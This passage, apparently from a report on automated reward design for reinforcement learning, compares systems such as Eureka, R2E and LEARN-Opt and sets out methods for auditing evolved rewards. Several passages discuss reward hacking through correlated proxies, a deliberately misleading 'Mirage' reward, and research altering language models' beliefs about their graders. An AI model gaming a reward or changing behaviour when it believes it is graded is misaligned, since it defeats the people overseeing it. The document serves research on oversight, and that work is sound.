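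*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported the best results in a comparison on six robot tasks. The system keeps the five best reward functions found so far and gives a language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making careful corrections, and combining existing rewards. It tests 80 candidates per task over five rounds.

In the table below, 0 is the performance of a policy trained on the task score alone, and 1 is that of a policy trained on an expert's reward. All four systems used the same language model and search budget.

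| System | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(The paper gives REvolve's average as 1.85, but its scores on the individual tasks average 1.97.)

Much of the difference comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The expert's reward led to a score of only 0.12 on it, so R2E's perfect score of 1 counts as eight times the expert level. R2E also leads on the other five tasks, but by less than its average lead across all six.

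In R2E, people provide the simulator code, the task description and the performance measure. The system selects rewards by that measure alone, and no person reviews them at any stage. If a reward led to a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted, the system would keep it.

### Judging the behaviour instead of the code

Some goals are hard to express as a score. Hazra and colleagues argue that anyone who could write a good fitness measure for a task such as driving could arguably write a good reward too. In the original version of REvolve, people watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the behaviour they prefer, and an Elo system converts their choices into fitness scores. People also mark which aspects they liked or want improved, and GPT-4 uses this feedback when it revises the reward. They can therefore reject bad driving without defining it or reading any code.

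This kind of feedback made a large difference in a racing game. GT Sophy, an agent that beat top human players of Gran Turismo, trained on a reward that reinforcement-learning experts and game designers had refined over time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different team from Eureka's, tried to replace that reward with one sentence asking the agent to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

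In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and a filter selected five for training. A second model compared videos and driving data from the trained agents and picked the best one. One of the researchers then commented on that agent's driving, and GPT-4o took the comment into account in the next round. The team ran this procedure ten times, along with two simpler versions:

| Version | Valid final agents | Better than GT Sophy |
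|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the researchers had seen among five GT Sophy agents. Without human comments, most agents were not valid. One of the study's authors wrote the comments, so an ordinary user's might have helped less. Still, a few comments about behaviour evidently gave people considerable influence over the outcome without writing any reward code themselves.

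The model that picked the best agents agreed with human experts in 74% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 79%. Using a model to choose between agents therefore seems to have hurt the results much less than using one to write the comments.

The racing experiment also shows how much can depend on the weights. GPT-4o wrote each reward as a weighted sum of components and set the weights. The researchers took one generated reward that had outperformed GT Sophy's and adjusted only the weights of the other generated rewards to match it as closely as possible. Their correlation with it rose to nearly 1 on average. GPT-4o had usually included suitable components, so the differences between its rewards were mostly in the weights. A person who approved only the list of components would have left most of those differences undecided.

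### When a model also defines success

The systems described so far still depend on people to define or judge success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that gives this job to a language model too. LEARN-Opt receives a description of a machine and a short objective such as "Open the cabinet door". The language model writes the reward functions and three separate programs that measure and rank the trained agents. The system then combines the three programs' rankings by vote to choose which reward to develop further.

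Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best rewards were about as good as Eureka's or better. But for both systems, the average reward was worse than the simulator's default on every task, so a user would need several runs and a way to recognise the good ones. LEARN-Opt searched without a human definition of success, but the researchers identified the good runs using performance measures they had written themselves.

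Similar methods have been used on physical robots. In *ENPIRE* (2026), people give feedback while AI coding agents build the safety constraints, the automatic resets and the test for success. The agents then improve the robot's policy on their own, so people check the test once but not each later change. In the first stage of *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent develops skills in simulation without even a fixed measure of success from people.

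*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called HARBOR that divides training in simulation into stages with a check between them. A designer could add similar checks so that a person reviews a new reward before any policy trains on it, although a program could do the checking instead.

### What people delegate

The table compares what people contribute to each kind of search and what they can do about the result.

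| Form of the reward | What people write | What the search sets | What people can read afterwards | Who could veto a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of event weights, as in Capture the Flag | Events, signs, starting range, mutation size and fitness measure | Sizes of the weights | Every weight | The researchers, by stopping the run |
| Evolved network, as in Cleanup and Harvest | Inputs, network size and fitness measure | Parameters of the network | A rough rule | The researchers, by stopping the run |
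| Code selected by a score, as in Eureka and R2E | Task description, simulator code and score | Terms, formulas and weights | The full code | Anyone who reads the code before its use |
| Code selected or revised using people's judgements, as in REvolve and Gran Turismo | Task description and feedback on behaviour | Terms, formulas and weights | The full code | The people who judge the behaviour, or a reader of the code |
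| Code with an automatic measure of success, as in LEARN-Opt | Machine description and objective | The reward and the measure of success | The code for both | Anyone who reads the code before its use |

In Capture the Flag, a program decided how much each event was worth relative to the others. When an evolved network computes the reward, people also delegate the rule that turns its inputs into a reward. A language model that writes code can choose what to reward, but in Eureka, REvolve and R2E a score or a person's judgement still determines which rewards survive. LEARN-Opt automates that choice too, and people provide only the description of the machine and the task.

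People write less of the reward as the search gains more freedom, but they may still be able to reject it. A person who checks only the final weights from population-based training misses the earlier weights the agent trained on. In Eureka and R2E, each policy trains on a single reward function from start to finish. After the search, both systems train new policies on the winning reward, so a person could read that function first and stop the final training if they objected.

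## Reading evolved reward weights

Anyone deciding whether to approve an evolved reward has to work out what its weights mean. This is difficult because a weight can rise without becoming more important, and a large weight can have less influence than a small one. Petrenko and colleagues' paper on training robot hands provides a good example because it lists both the starting and final weights.

### Five coefficients that all rose

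The values come from the highest-scoring agent in one run, in which two robot arms had to turn an object to match a target position.

| Coefficient | Start | End | Change | Change relative to the success bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the object, α_reach | 50 | 74.8 | +49.6% | +13.1% |
| Lifting it, α_pick | 20 | 22.1 | +10.5% | −16.5% |
| Bonus for lifting it fully, r_picked | 300 | 414.4 | +38.1% | +4.4% |
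| Moving it to the target, α_target | 200 | 263.5 | +31.8% | −0.4% |
| Success bonus, r_success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 | +32.3% | 0 |

Only the relative sizes of the weights set the robot's priorities, so the increases in the fourth column do not mean that everything became more important to it. A common increase also had little effect on learning here. The training method normalised returns, so larger rewards did not produce larger updates, and the entropy coefficient was 0, so there was no entropy bonus for larger rewards to outweigh. The one exception is the penalty for fast movements, which shrank relative to the rest because the search did not tune it.

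The last column is more informative. Relative to the success bonus, the reaching reward grew by about an eighth, the lifting reward fell by about a sixth, and the other two barely changed. These figures depend on the denominator. Relative to the lifting reward, for example, all the others grew by 19% to 35%. The success bonus is a convenient denominator because it is closest to the goal.

These shifts are small for this search. A mutation multiplied or divided a coefficient by a random number between 1.1 and 1.5, so a single one could have caused a larger shift than any in the last column.

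The start and end values also don't show how often a setting changed. Consider two other settings from the same agent, assuming that they began at the listed values and followed the ordinary mutation rule. The limit on how far each update can move the policy rose from 0.1 to 0.2564, which took at least three mutations, because two can multiply a setting by at most 2.25. The limit on the size of the gradient rose from 1 to only 1.028, less than any single mutation could produce, so at least two changes partly cancelled out. The reward coefficients may also have moved a long way and come back, in which case the robot trained for a time on values that the paper does not list.

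An auditor could conclude from this run that the agent's final reward kept roughly the priorities its designers started with, but the run doesn't show that robots learn better with more reward for reaching and less for lifting. Both shifts could have happened by chance, or spread because they were copied along with a good network, and a second run might end with the opposite pattern.

### Weight times frequency

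The five coefficients also have different units. The success bonus is an amount per success, while α_reach is an amount per metre. To compare them, an auditor has to estimate how much reward each one produces. Suppose the hand starts 50 cm from the object, lifts it over ten steps at an average height of 7.5 cm, and then moves it 50 cm to the target. Measuring distances in metres, the attempt earns:

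| Source of reward | Starting values | Share | Final values | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 25 | 1.7% | 37.4 | 1.9% |
| Lifting | 15 | 1.0% | 16.6 | 0.9% |
| Bonus for lifting fully | 300 | 20.8% | 414.4 | 21.6% |
| Moving to the target | 100 | 6.9% | 131.8 | 6.9% |
| Success | 1,000 | 69.4% | 1,322.7 | 68.8% |

The composition of the reward hardly changed. The reward for reaching had the largest relative increase, but its share of the total rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

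An event with a low weight can supply most of an agent's points if it happens often. In a hypothetical Capture the Flag match scored in Quake points, an agent captures the flag three times and tags thirty opponents who are not carrying it. A capture has six times the weight of a tag, but the agent earns 3 × 6 = 18 points from captures and 30 × 1 = 30 from tags.

The difference can be even greater when a channel gives reward at every step. In the 2019 soccer experiments, a player that ran towards the ball at one metre per second for a full match would collect 900 units from that channel. Its team could score only once, because the first goal ended the match. If the weight on running were a hundredth of the weight on scoring, running would still earn as much undiscounted reward as nine goals.

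However, total reward can be misleading too. If the agent in the hypothetical match would make about thirty tags however it played, those 30 points would have little effect on what it learned. Training responds to differences between ways of playing:

gain from a change in play = w₁Δn₁ + w₂Δn₂ + w₃Δn₃ + …

Here Δn is the change in how often each event happens. An agent that gives up one capture loses a point if it makes five extra tags in return, and gains a point if it makes seven.

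Suppose a trip to fetch and capture the flag takes 20 seconds. The trip earns 7 points, including the pick-up, so an agent that hunted opponents instead would need more than seven tags in that time to do better. Thirty tags in a five-minute match is only two every 20 seconds, so capturing could still be the better use of the agent's time, even though tags earn more points over the match. An auditor therefore needs event counts from at least two ways of playing to judge what a reward favours.

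### Adding the discount factor

Event counts still don't reflect when rewards arrive. When the rewards are Quake points, discounting makes a capture about 12 seconds away worth only as much to the agent as an immediate tag.

The agent may not have to choose between tagging an opponent and capturing the flag. If tagging a nearby opponent takes one second, doing so first lowers the discounted value of the capture by only 14%. Discounting matters most when taking the early reward makes the later one much less likely.

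Small changes in the discount factor can also have a larger effect than visible changes in the reward weights. In the robot run, the search lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9888, which reduced the weight of a reward 200 steps in the future from 0.134 to 0.105. This 22% drop is larger than the change in any coefficient relative to the success bonus.

Some agents provide a more direct measure. The soccer players with separate discount factors also predicted future reward separately for each channel. These predictions combine the weight, the expected frequency and the discount factor, so Liu and colleagues could see which channels dominated at each point in a match. But because they predict total reward under the player's current behaviour, a channel can dominate when the player expects that reward whatever it does next. Formal distances between reward functions also compare whole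 rewards instead of single weights.

### What repeated runs reveal

Repeating a run with new random starting networks shows which changes recur. Liu and colleagues ran one soccer experiment three times. They reasoned that a setting with little effect on performance should drift differently in each run, because other settings determine which agents get copied. The learning rate of the network that predicts future reward evolved consistently, so they concluded that performance was more sensitive to it than to the policy's learning rate.

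The paper doesn't mention the reward weights when discussing the three runs, and it doesn't specify whether the repeated experiment included the two speed rewards. The repeated experiment therefore can't confirm the trends in the reward weights, such as the falling weight on running to the ball.

Three runs are rather few for judging which weights affect winning. A weight that has no effect is about equally likely to rise or fall relative to the others, so it moves in the same direction in all three runs about one time in four. Among thirteen such weights, about three would look consistent by chance. With eight runs, the chance for each weight drops to about 1 in 128.

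Absolute weights are even less reliable, because random changes of 20% slowly shrink them. After 22 such changes without selection, a weight would end below its starting value 74% of the time, and it would change in the same direction in all three runs 42% of the time. Auditors should therefore compare the ratios between weights across runs.

A weight that drifts differently in each run may still affect behaviour. In the simulation by Kanagawa and Doya, agents survived with either a penalty or a bonus for moving, which are very different incentives. Inconsistent drift suggests that selection did not strongly favour any value, so the weight is largely due to chance. An auditor should look closely at such a weight if it affects something people care about, such as how roughly a robot moves.

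Runs can also differ because one found a different strategy. Petrenko and colleagues trained populations of 8, 16 and 32 robots to turn an object with one arm, and only the largest population found good solutions with a higher discount factor. Its best robot sometimes put the object back on the table, rotated it there and picked it up again, which was slower but reduced the risk of dropping it. This strategy plausibly benefits from a longer time horizon. The runs were not true repetitions because the populations differed in size, but the result is a reason not to dismiss a setting just because its final value varies.

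### What a useful record contains

The Capture the Flag paper by Jaderberg and colleagues plots only three of the thirteen reward weights. The agent's own flag captures are not among them, so readers can't tell how the reward for scoring changed. A record that allowed an outsider to check the search would include:

- every reward weight, discount factor and other setting of each agent, with the training step at which it changed
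- which agent copied which, and which settings it took
- the fitness of both agents at the time of the copy, and the number of matches behind each estimate
- how often each event happened per match
- the settings and fitness of the variants that the search discarded, with saved networks where possible.

The lineage matters because an agent's number in the population does not identify its history. If agent 7 copies agent 12, a graph of agent 7's reward weights shows its own values before the copy and values inherited from agent 12 afterward. But the network it copied was trained with agent 12's earlier reward weights. In soccer, crossover lets an agent copy another agent's network while keeping some of its own reward weights, so a complete record must trace the descent of each reward weight separately.

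The discarded variants provide a comparison group. The 13,500 possible alterations in Capture the Flag would include about 675 changes to each weight, roughly half of them increases. Researchers could check whether agents with a higher pick-up weight survived the next comparisons more often than agents with a lower one. Similar survival rates would suggest drift. This evidence would be much better than three curves, though weaker than 675 independent experiments because many of the agents would be closely related.

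The thirteen reward weights and eight other settings for 13,500 alterations are easy to store, since they come to about 280,000 numbers, or a few megabytes. Saved networks take far more space, so a team might keep only some of them.

Common software already records part of this. Ray's *Guide to Population Based Training (PBT)* describes a log that lists, for each exchange, the two agents involved, how long each had trained, and the old and new settings. The log omits fitness, but the software stores each agent's scores separately, so a team could match them to the exchanges. The robot system also keeps most of the necessary data, because its agents communicate through a shared folder of their saved networks and past scores.

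Ray's replay tool can also use a recorded schedule to train one new agent from scratch, changing the agent's settings at the recorded times. If the new agent performs as well as the original, the schedule alone was probably enough. If it does much worse, the original may have depended on networks it copied during training. The result would be harder to interpret in a competitive game, because the new agent would also need suitable opponents.

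### Reward Reports

A log of settings doesn't record why people set up the search as they did. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a standard document for recording those reasons, covering a system's purpose, the people it affects, its reward, its evaluation and its maintenance. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposed writing the report in advance, alongside existing formats that describe datasets and trained models. In the later version, developers keep updating the report. Evolved rewards require these updates because a team can describe the search before training, but not the weights it will find.

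The table applies some of the template's questions to Capture the Flag, with answers based on the 2018 paper.

| Subject of the question | Answer for Capture the Flag |
|---|---|
| Measures included in the reward | Thirteen events, each with a fixed sign |
| Measures used for tuning but left out of the reward | Estimated chance of winning, from Elo ratings |
| How the team scaled the terms of the reward | Random starting weights, then copying and changes of 20% |
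| Period during which the reward was in use | At least 1,000 matches for each version, with no list of versions |
| Results under alternative specifications | Runs with fixed Quake points, and with wins and losses only |
| History of changes and reasons for them | Curves for three weights |

The paper answers the questions about the design of the search quite well, but it has little information about the resulting rewards. The template would not necessarily close this gap, because a team could answer the question about scaling with "population-based training" without listing any weights. For evolved rewards, the report should include the final weights and a link to the full record.

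The history of changes is also harder to write than for a reward that people update by hand. Gilbert and colleagues want it to include the reason for each update, but in population-based training the immediate reason for a copy is always that another agent had a higher score. That doesn't explain why any particular weight should be larger or smaller. Software could record each copy, and a person could periodically summarise the main trends and the strength of the evidence for them.

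The template also has a place for events that should prompt a new review, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. A team could require a review whenever the ratio between two important weights had changed by a factor of three. This would be more practical than checking thousands of changes one by one, but the team would have to decide in advance which ratios mattered.

Reward Reports are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has a related legal requirement. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems, including how a version relates to earlier ones and what the system is designed to optimise for. Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, has a similar rule for general-purpose AI models, which also covers "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

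These rules could cover a commercial robot with an evolved reward if it counted as high-risk, though they were not written for game-playing research agents. The robot's developer might then write that the system optimises for completed tasks, which would correctly describe the fitness measure but omit the reward used to train the policy. A description of both loops would name the fitness measure, list the reward weights and discount factors, and explain how the search had changed them.

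## Testing what an evolved reward does

A complete record of an evolved reward shows what the agent was rewarded for at each stage, but not how the agent would have behaved with a different reward. Finding that out requires tests, and the ones that take the least compute need no new training.

### Comparing two rewards without training

Subtracting one table of weights from another is a poor way to compare them. Doubling every weight changes all the numbers but none of the priorities, and potential-based shaping can change the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. For a reward R(s, s′) that depends only on the old state s and the new state s′, it works like this:

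1. *Remove shaping.* EPIC replaces each reward with C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm. Here m(s) is the average reward for a move from state s to a random state, and m is the average over all moves. If someone adds a potential to the reward, the changes in these terms cancel out.
2. *Rescale.* EPIC compares the adjusted rewards by their correlation ρ, which stays the same if one of them doubles.
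3. *Measure the distance.* The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a player is alone on a map with one flag, and the goal is to capture it. The player is either carrying the flag or not, so only four moves are possible. With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on each move, four rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | Stay without flag | Pick up | Keep carrying | Capture | Distance from the goal |
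|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal with shaping | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick-up only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Carrying only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |

The second reward is the first with a potential of 1 for holding the flag, though the two look very different. Step 1 turns both into the same four numbers: −0.225, 0.225, −0.275 and 0.275. A player that picks up the flag at once and captures it on the next step has a return of 0.9 under either reward. The pick-up reward is close to the goal because the player has to capture the flag before picking it up again. Under the carrying reward, the best plan is to hold the flag forever without ever scoring.

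Measuring the distance between two rewards can also reveal differences that don't show up in training. Gleave and colleagues compared two grid-world rewards that have the same best policy when the agent always moves where it intends to. The distance between the rewards was 0.27, and their best policies differ if the agent can slip, because one reward then makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff.

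*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the general procedure but changes the first step so that it also averages over the possible results of an action. Suppose half of an agent's attempts to tag an opponent succeed. A reward of 2 for each success has the same average as a reward of 1 for each attempt, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero, but the EPIC distance is not. The STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

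STARC also limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under reward R₁. If reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch R₂ approves of would be costly under R₁. EPIC's own guarantee is weaker because it depends on the size of the individual rewards, which shaping can inflate. In randomly generated environments with 32 states, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

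These distances are harder to measure in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between two equivalent rewards as 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, and all four comparisons were in the right order, so the estimates were useful for ranking but not as absolute values.

EPIC also needs rewards for many moves that an agent never makes. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of squares, although an agent that can only step to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different moves. They propose a version of EPIC with extra correction terms for such cases. They also suggest using reward distances to screen rewards before training, which would suit a team that wants to approve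 a reward first.

In Capture the Flag, the result of an action also depends on three other players. Skalse and colleagues leave games with several learners to future work. An auditor could use saved agents as the other three players and treat them as part of the environment, but the distance would then apply only to matches with those agents.

### Why a small distance can mislead

EPIC's guarantee says that training perfectly on the wrong reward costs at most

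16 × K × ‖R‖ × D ÷ (1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1, and it is larger if the sample contains too few of the moves that the best policies make. Suppose every reward is either 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 1. A distance of 0.1 then guarantees only that the loss is at most 160, when the largest possible loss is 200. At 0.125 or above, the guarantee says nothing.

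The choice of sample can matter even more. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They designed one of these rewards, called Mirage, to produce a misleadingly small distance. It matches the true reward almost everywhere but gives a higher reward in a distant spot than at the goal. The table compares distances measured on random movement with those measured on a mixture of random and expert movement. The last two columns show returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

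| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | New agent | Agent trained alongside the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | – |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | – |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | – |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | – |
| Learned with an agent, from states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −5.4 |
| Learned with an agent, from states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −5.1 |

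When measured on random movement, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than two rewards that worked well, because random movement rarely reached the distant spot. In the mixture, the agent went around the wall more often, which exposed the problem.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found similar failures in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the training of language models. For example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. This correlation no longer held when agents were trained to maximise speed, and journeys took longer than under ordinary driving. Their remedy penalises the agent for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under ordinary behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of the problem.

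Selection partly protects an evolved reward from this, but only until someone reuses the reward. An auditor should therefore measure distances on matches played by agents that have trained on the reward for a long time, as well as on earlier matches.

### Distance from the fitness measure

An evolved reward's distance from the goal of winning is a poor measure of its quality, because the reward is meant to help the agent learn, and a reward can match the goal perfectly without doing that. A reward for only wins and losses has a distance of zero, but Capture the Flag agents learned nothing from it. EPIC is also designed to be unaffected by potential-based shaping, so it cannot distinguish a sparse reward from a shaped version that is much easier to learn from.

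Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define a reward as perfectly accurate if it ranks every pair of answers correctly, however small the differences between scores. But small differences slow training. If the scores of a model's likely answers have variance V, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). Bringing the scores ten times closer together divides V by 100, which makes this minimum time about 4.6 times longer.

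"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that, for a simplified type of model, a perfectly accurate reward can be far slower to learn from than a very inaccurate one, and that different models can need different rewards. In its experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes led to better results than training on the true one. This fits the grid-world experiments, where the best reward depended on the learner's limits.

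*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances between reward functions as particularly suitable when data with the true reward is available. That suits a learned reward meant to copy a known one, but an evolved reward isn't meant to copy anything. Distances are more useful for comparing it with other candidates, such as the reward with the designers' weights or the final rewards from repeated runs. An auditor can also examine the moves on which two rewards disagree most.

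### Training new agents

The most direct test of how well a reward works for training is to train new agents with it. One version, already suggested for Capture the Flag, starts from random networks and keeps the final evolved reward weights fixed. This tests whether the final weights are enough without the earlier ones.

In the maze experiment, the last two rewards came from a method that learns a reward and trains an agent on it at the same time. The agents trained alongside these rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards did five to six times worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original agents made, but not for those an untrained agent makes. Evolved weights could have the same weakness, since they also develop alongside the agents that use them.

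Neither Jaderberg and colleagues, for Capture the Flag, nor Liu and colleagues, for their 2019 soccer players, report a training run with the final reward weights held fixed. Eureka and R2E, which search for reward code, do train new policies on the winning reward. Capture the Flag's nearest equivalent to a test with the designers' values is its comparison with Quake points, but Quake points also reward fewer kinds of event, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

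Setting one weight to zero tests whether agents need that reward. The result can be misleading when two rewards encourage similar behaviour. For example, an agent that tags a flag carrier can often return the flag moments later. Removing the reward for either action might change little because the other reward still encourages defence, while removing both could change a lot. With 13 weights, testing each one separately takes 13 sets of runs, and testing every pair takes another 78.

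Each comparison also needs repeated runs. Suppose ratings typically vary by 30 points between runs with the same reward. Reliably detecting a difference of 30 points would then take about 16 runs with each reward, while detecting 60 points would take about four. The new agents should all play against the same outside opponents, since win rates within a population only compare its agents with each other. Researchers should also compare side effects, such as how often agents tag opponents or how roughly a robot moves, because two rewards could lead to equal win rates but very different behaviour.

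### Separate predictions for each channel

The soccer players' separate predictions for each reward channel came from a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. The policy learned to favor actions for which the critic predicted more total reward, so the separate predictions can help explain why the policy changed as it did.

An auditor could compare the critic's predictions for two actions in the same situation. Suppose passing instead of dribbling changes the expected reward by these amounts:

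| Channel | Change from passing |
|---|---|
| Scoring | +0.30 |
| Conceding | +0.05 |
| Ball to goal | −0.10 |
| Running to the ball | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.20 |

The two goal channels make passing better overall, even though both speed rewards favour dribbling. Comparing actions also leaves out expected reward that is the same whatever the player does. However, the critic's estimates can be wrong, especially for actions that the player rarely takes.

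The Capture the Flag agents predicted only their total reward. An auditor could use recorded matches to train thirteen predictors, one for each event, without changing the agent.

### Changing what an agent observes

The soccer test that altered other players' positions measured *counterfactual policy divergence*, or how much a player's choice of action depends on one part of what it observes. At each step, Liu and colleagues replaced that part with ten valid alternatives. They then compared the probabilities of the player's actions before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

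D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) ÷ q(a)]

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a with the original and the altered observation. If a player can only pass or dribble, and it passes 80% of the time with its teammate in the original position and 50% of the time with the teammate moved, the divergence is 0.19. If moving the teammate doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero.

The teammate's position affected the players more than either opponent's position did, particularly between 5 and 20 billion training steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that players learned to use a teammate before they responded much to opponents. But the measure doesn't show what a player uses the information for. A player that tracked its teammate to take the ball away could have the same score as one that passed.

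This test used players without memory, because a memory would still contain the real positions from earlier steps. The Capture the Flag agents had memory, but an auditor could load an agent's saved memory, change only the latest observation and measure the immediate effect.

The most interesting observation to change might be the agent's own last reward. An auditor could show the agent a large reward when nothing had happened, or hide the reward for a pick-up. If the agent's actions hardly changed, it would probably not be relying on that signal in the situations tested. A large change would be harder to interpret, since the agent might be using the reward as information about the match. Højmark and colleagues did something related with language models by changing what the models believed about their graders. Game agents have no such written beliefs to change, but an auditor can still alter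 one input and watch for a change in behaviour.

### Behaviour clusters in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues used an automatic method to sort the agents' behaviour into 32 types:

1. They recorded 1,000 matches for each kind of agent, always against the same kind of scripted bot.
2. They divided the matches into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent could see its teammate.
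3. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers.
4. A statistical model sorted 400,000 of these clips into 32 clusters of similar behaviour.

The clusters included following a teammate, waiting in the opponents' base and defending the home base. Researchers can compare agents by the share of time they spend in each cluster. By this measure, the agents were most similar to human players after 200,000 matches, less than halfway through training. Researchers could also compare agents trained on different rewards this way, although a rare but dangerous behaviour might not get its own cluster.

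These clusters are the basis for the link between the growing penalty for opponents' captures and the rise in home defence late in training. The penalty could plausibly have caused the defence, but other things were changing too. The opponents were getting better at capturing flags, which would have made defending more worthwhile even with a fixed penalty. The agents were also becoming more skilled and may only then have been able to defend well. It's even possible that the agents that defended best were copied because they won, and happened to carry a larger penalty.

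Thirty-two behaviours and thirteen weights make 416 possible pairs, and some would rise together by chance. Jaderberg and colleagues describe defence as resurging, which suggests that it had also been common earlier, before the penalty grew.

Branching the training run would be a better test. Researchers could copy a saved agent from the middle of training, double the penalty in half of the copies and train them all against the same opponents. If the copies with the larger penalty defended more, that would be good evidence that the penalty encourages defence. All the copies would start with the same network and training history, so these could not explain a consistent difference between the two groups.

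### An audit of a thirteen-weight agent

Suppose an auditor receives a finished Capture the Flag agent with its match records, some saved earlier networks and a table of thirteen evolved weights. The relative weights include 0.5 for picking up the flag, 2 for capturing it and 1.5 for tagging an opponent who isn't carrying the flag. The tests below are ordered by how much effort they take.

| Test | Method | Extra training |
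|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Compare the returns from a few simple plans | None |
| Match records | Count events, train separate predictors for them and compare the reward with alternatives | None for the agent |
| Staged situations | Put the agent where two plans conflict, and change its observations | None |
| Branches | Train copies of the agent with one weight changed | 0.72 billion steps |
| New populations | Train from scratch with different rewards | 480 billion steps |

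One way to test an evolved reward is to calculate the discounted return of different behaviours. Picking up the flag after ten seconds and capturing it after twenty has a return of 0.21, while tagging an opponent at each of those times has a return of 0.41. The reward may therefore favour tagging opponents over capturing flags, which isn't obvious from any single weight.

The auditor uses match records to check whether an agent that hunts opponents can make two tags in twenty seconds. The auditor also checks whether tagging leads to captures, because an agent that removes a defender first may be playing well. If other runs of the search are available, the auditor measures the distances between their final rewards, because a high value for tagging in only one run could easily be due to chance.

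An auditor can test the agent in staged situations. Suppose the score is level with 30 seconds left, and the agent has time to capture the unguarded enemy flag, but an opponent without a flag is nearby. The auditor tries 1,000 variations with different maps and positions. If the agent usually chases the opponent and misses its chance to win, the problem is in the policy as well as the reward. If it usually goes for the flag, the auditor has less reason to worry about this agent but could still have doubts about reusing its reward.

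The auditor trains eight copies of the agent for 20,000 matches each, four with the original tagging weight and four with half of it. At half the weight, two tags are worth about as much as the trip to capture the flag. All eight copies play with and against the same saved agents. If the half-weight copies tag less and win more, the original weight was probably too high at this stage of training. Every copy starts from a network trained on the original weights, so previously learned behavior could hide part of the effect.

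The auditor trains eight new populations of 30 agents, four with the evolved weights frozen and four with weights that people chose for the same thirteen events. This takes more than 600 times as much compute as the branches and would detect only fairly large differences, so it is probably worth doing only if someone plans to train more agents on the reward. Setting individual weights to zero would take even more compute, so the auditor should limit that test to weights flagged in the earlier tests.

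After these tests, the auditor would know a lot about what the reward encourages and how the agent behaves in the situations tested, but would be less certain what the policy aims for. An agent that goes for the flag in all 1,000 variations might be pursuing the flag itself, the colour of the flag's room, winning, or the reward that follows. The auditor can distinguish some of these aims by staging more situations, such as moving the flag to a grey room, but only after thinking of the alternative to test.

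Training new populations would not establish the audited agent's aims either, because two agents can learn different aims from the same reward. The audited agent might also behave differently against opponents or on maps that the tests did not include.
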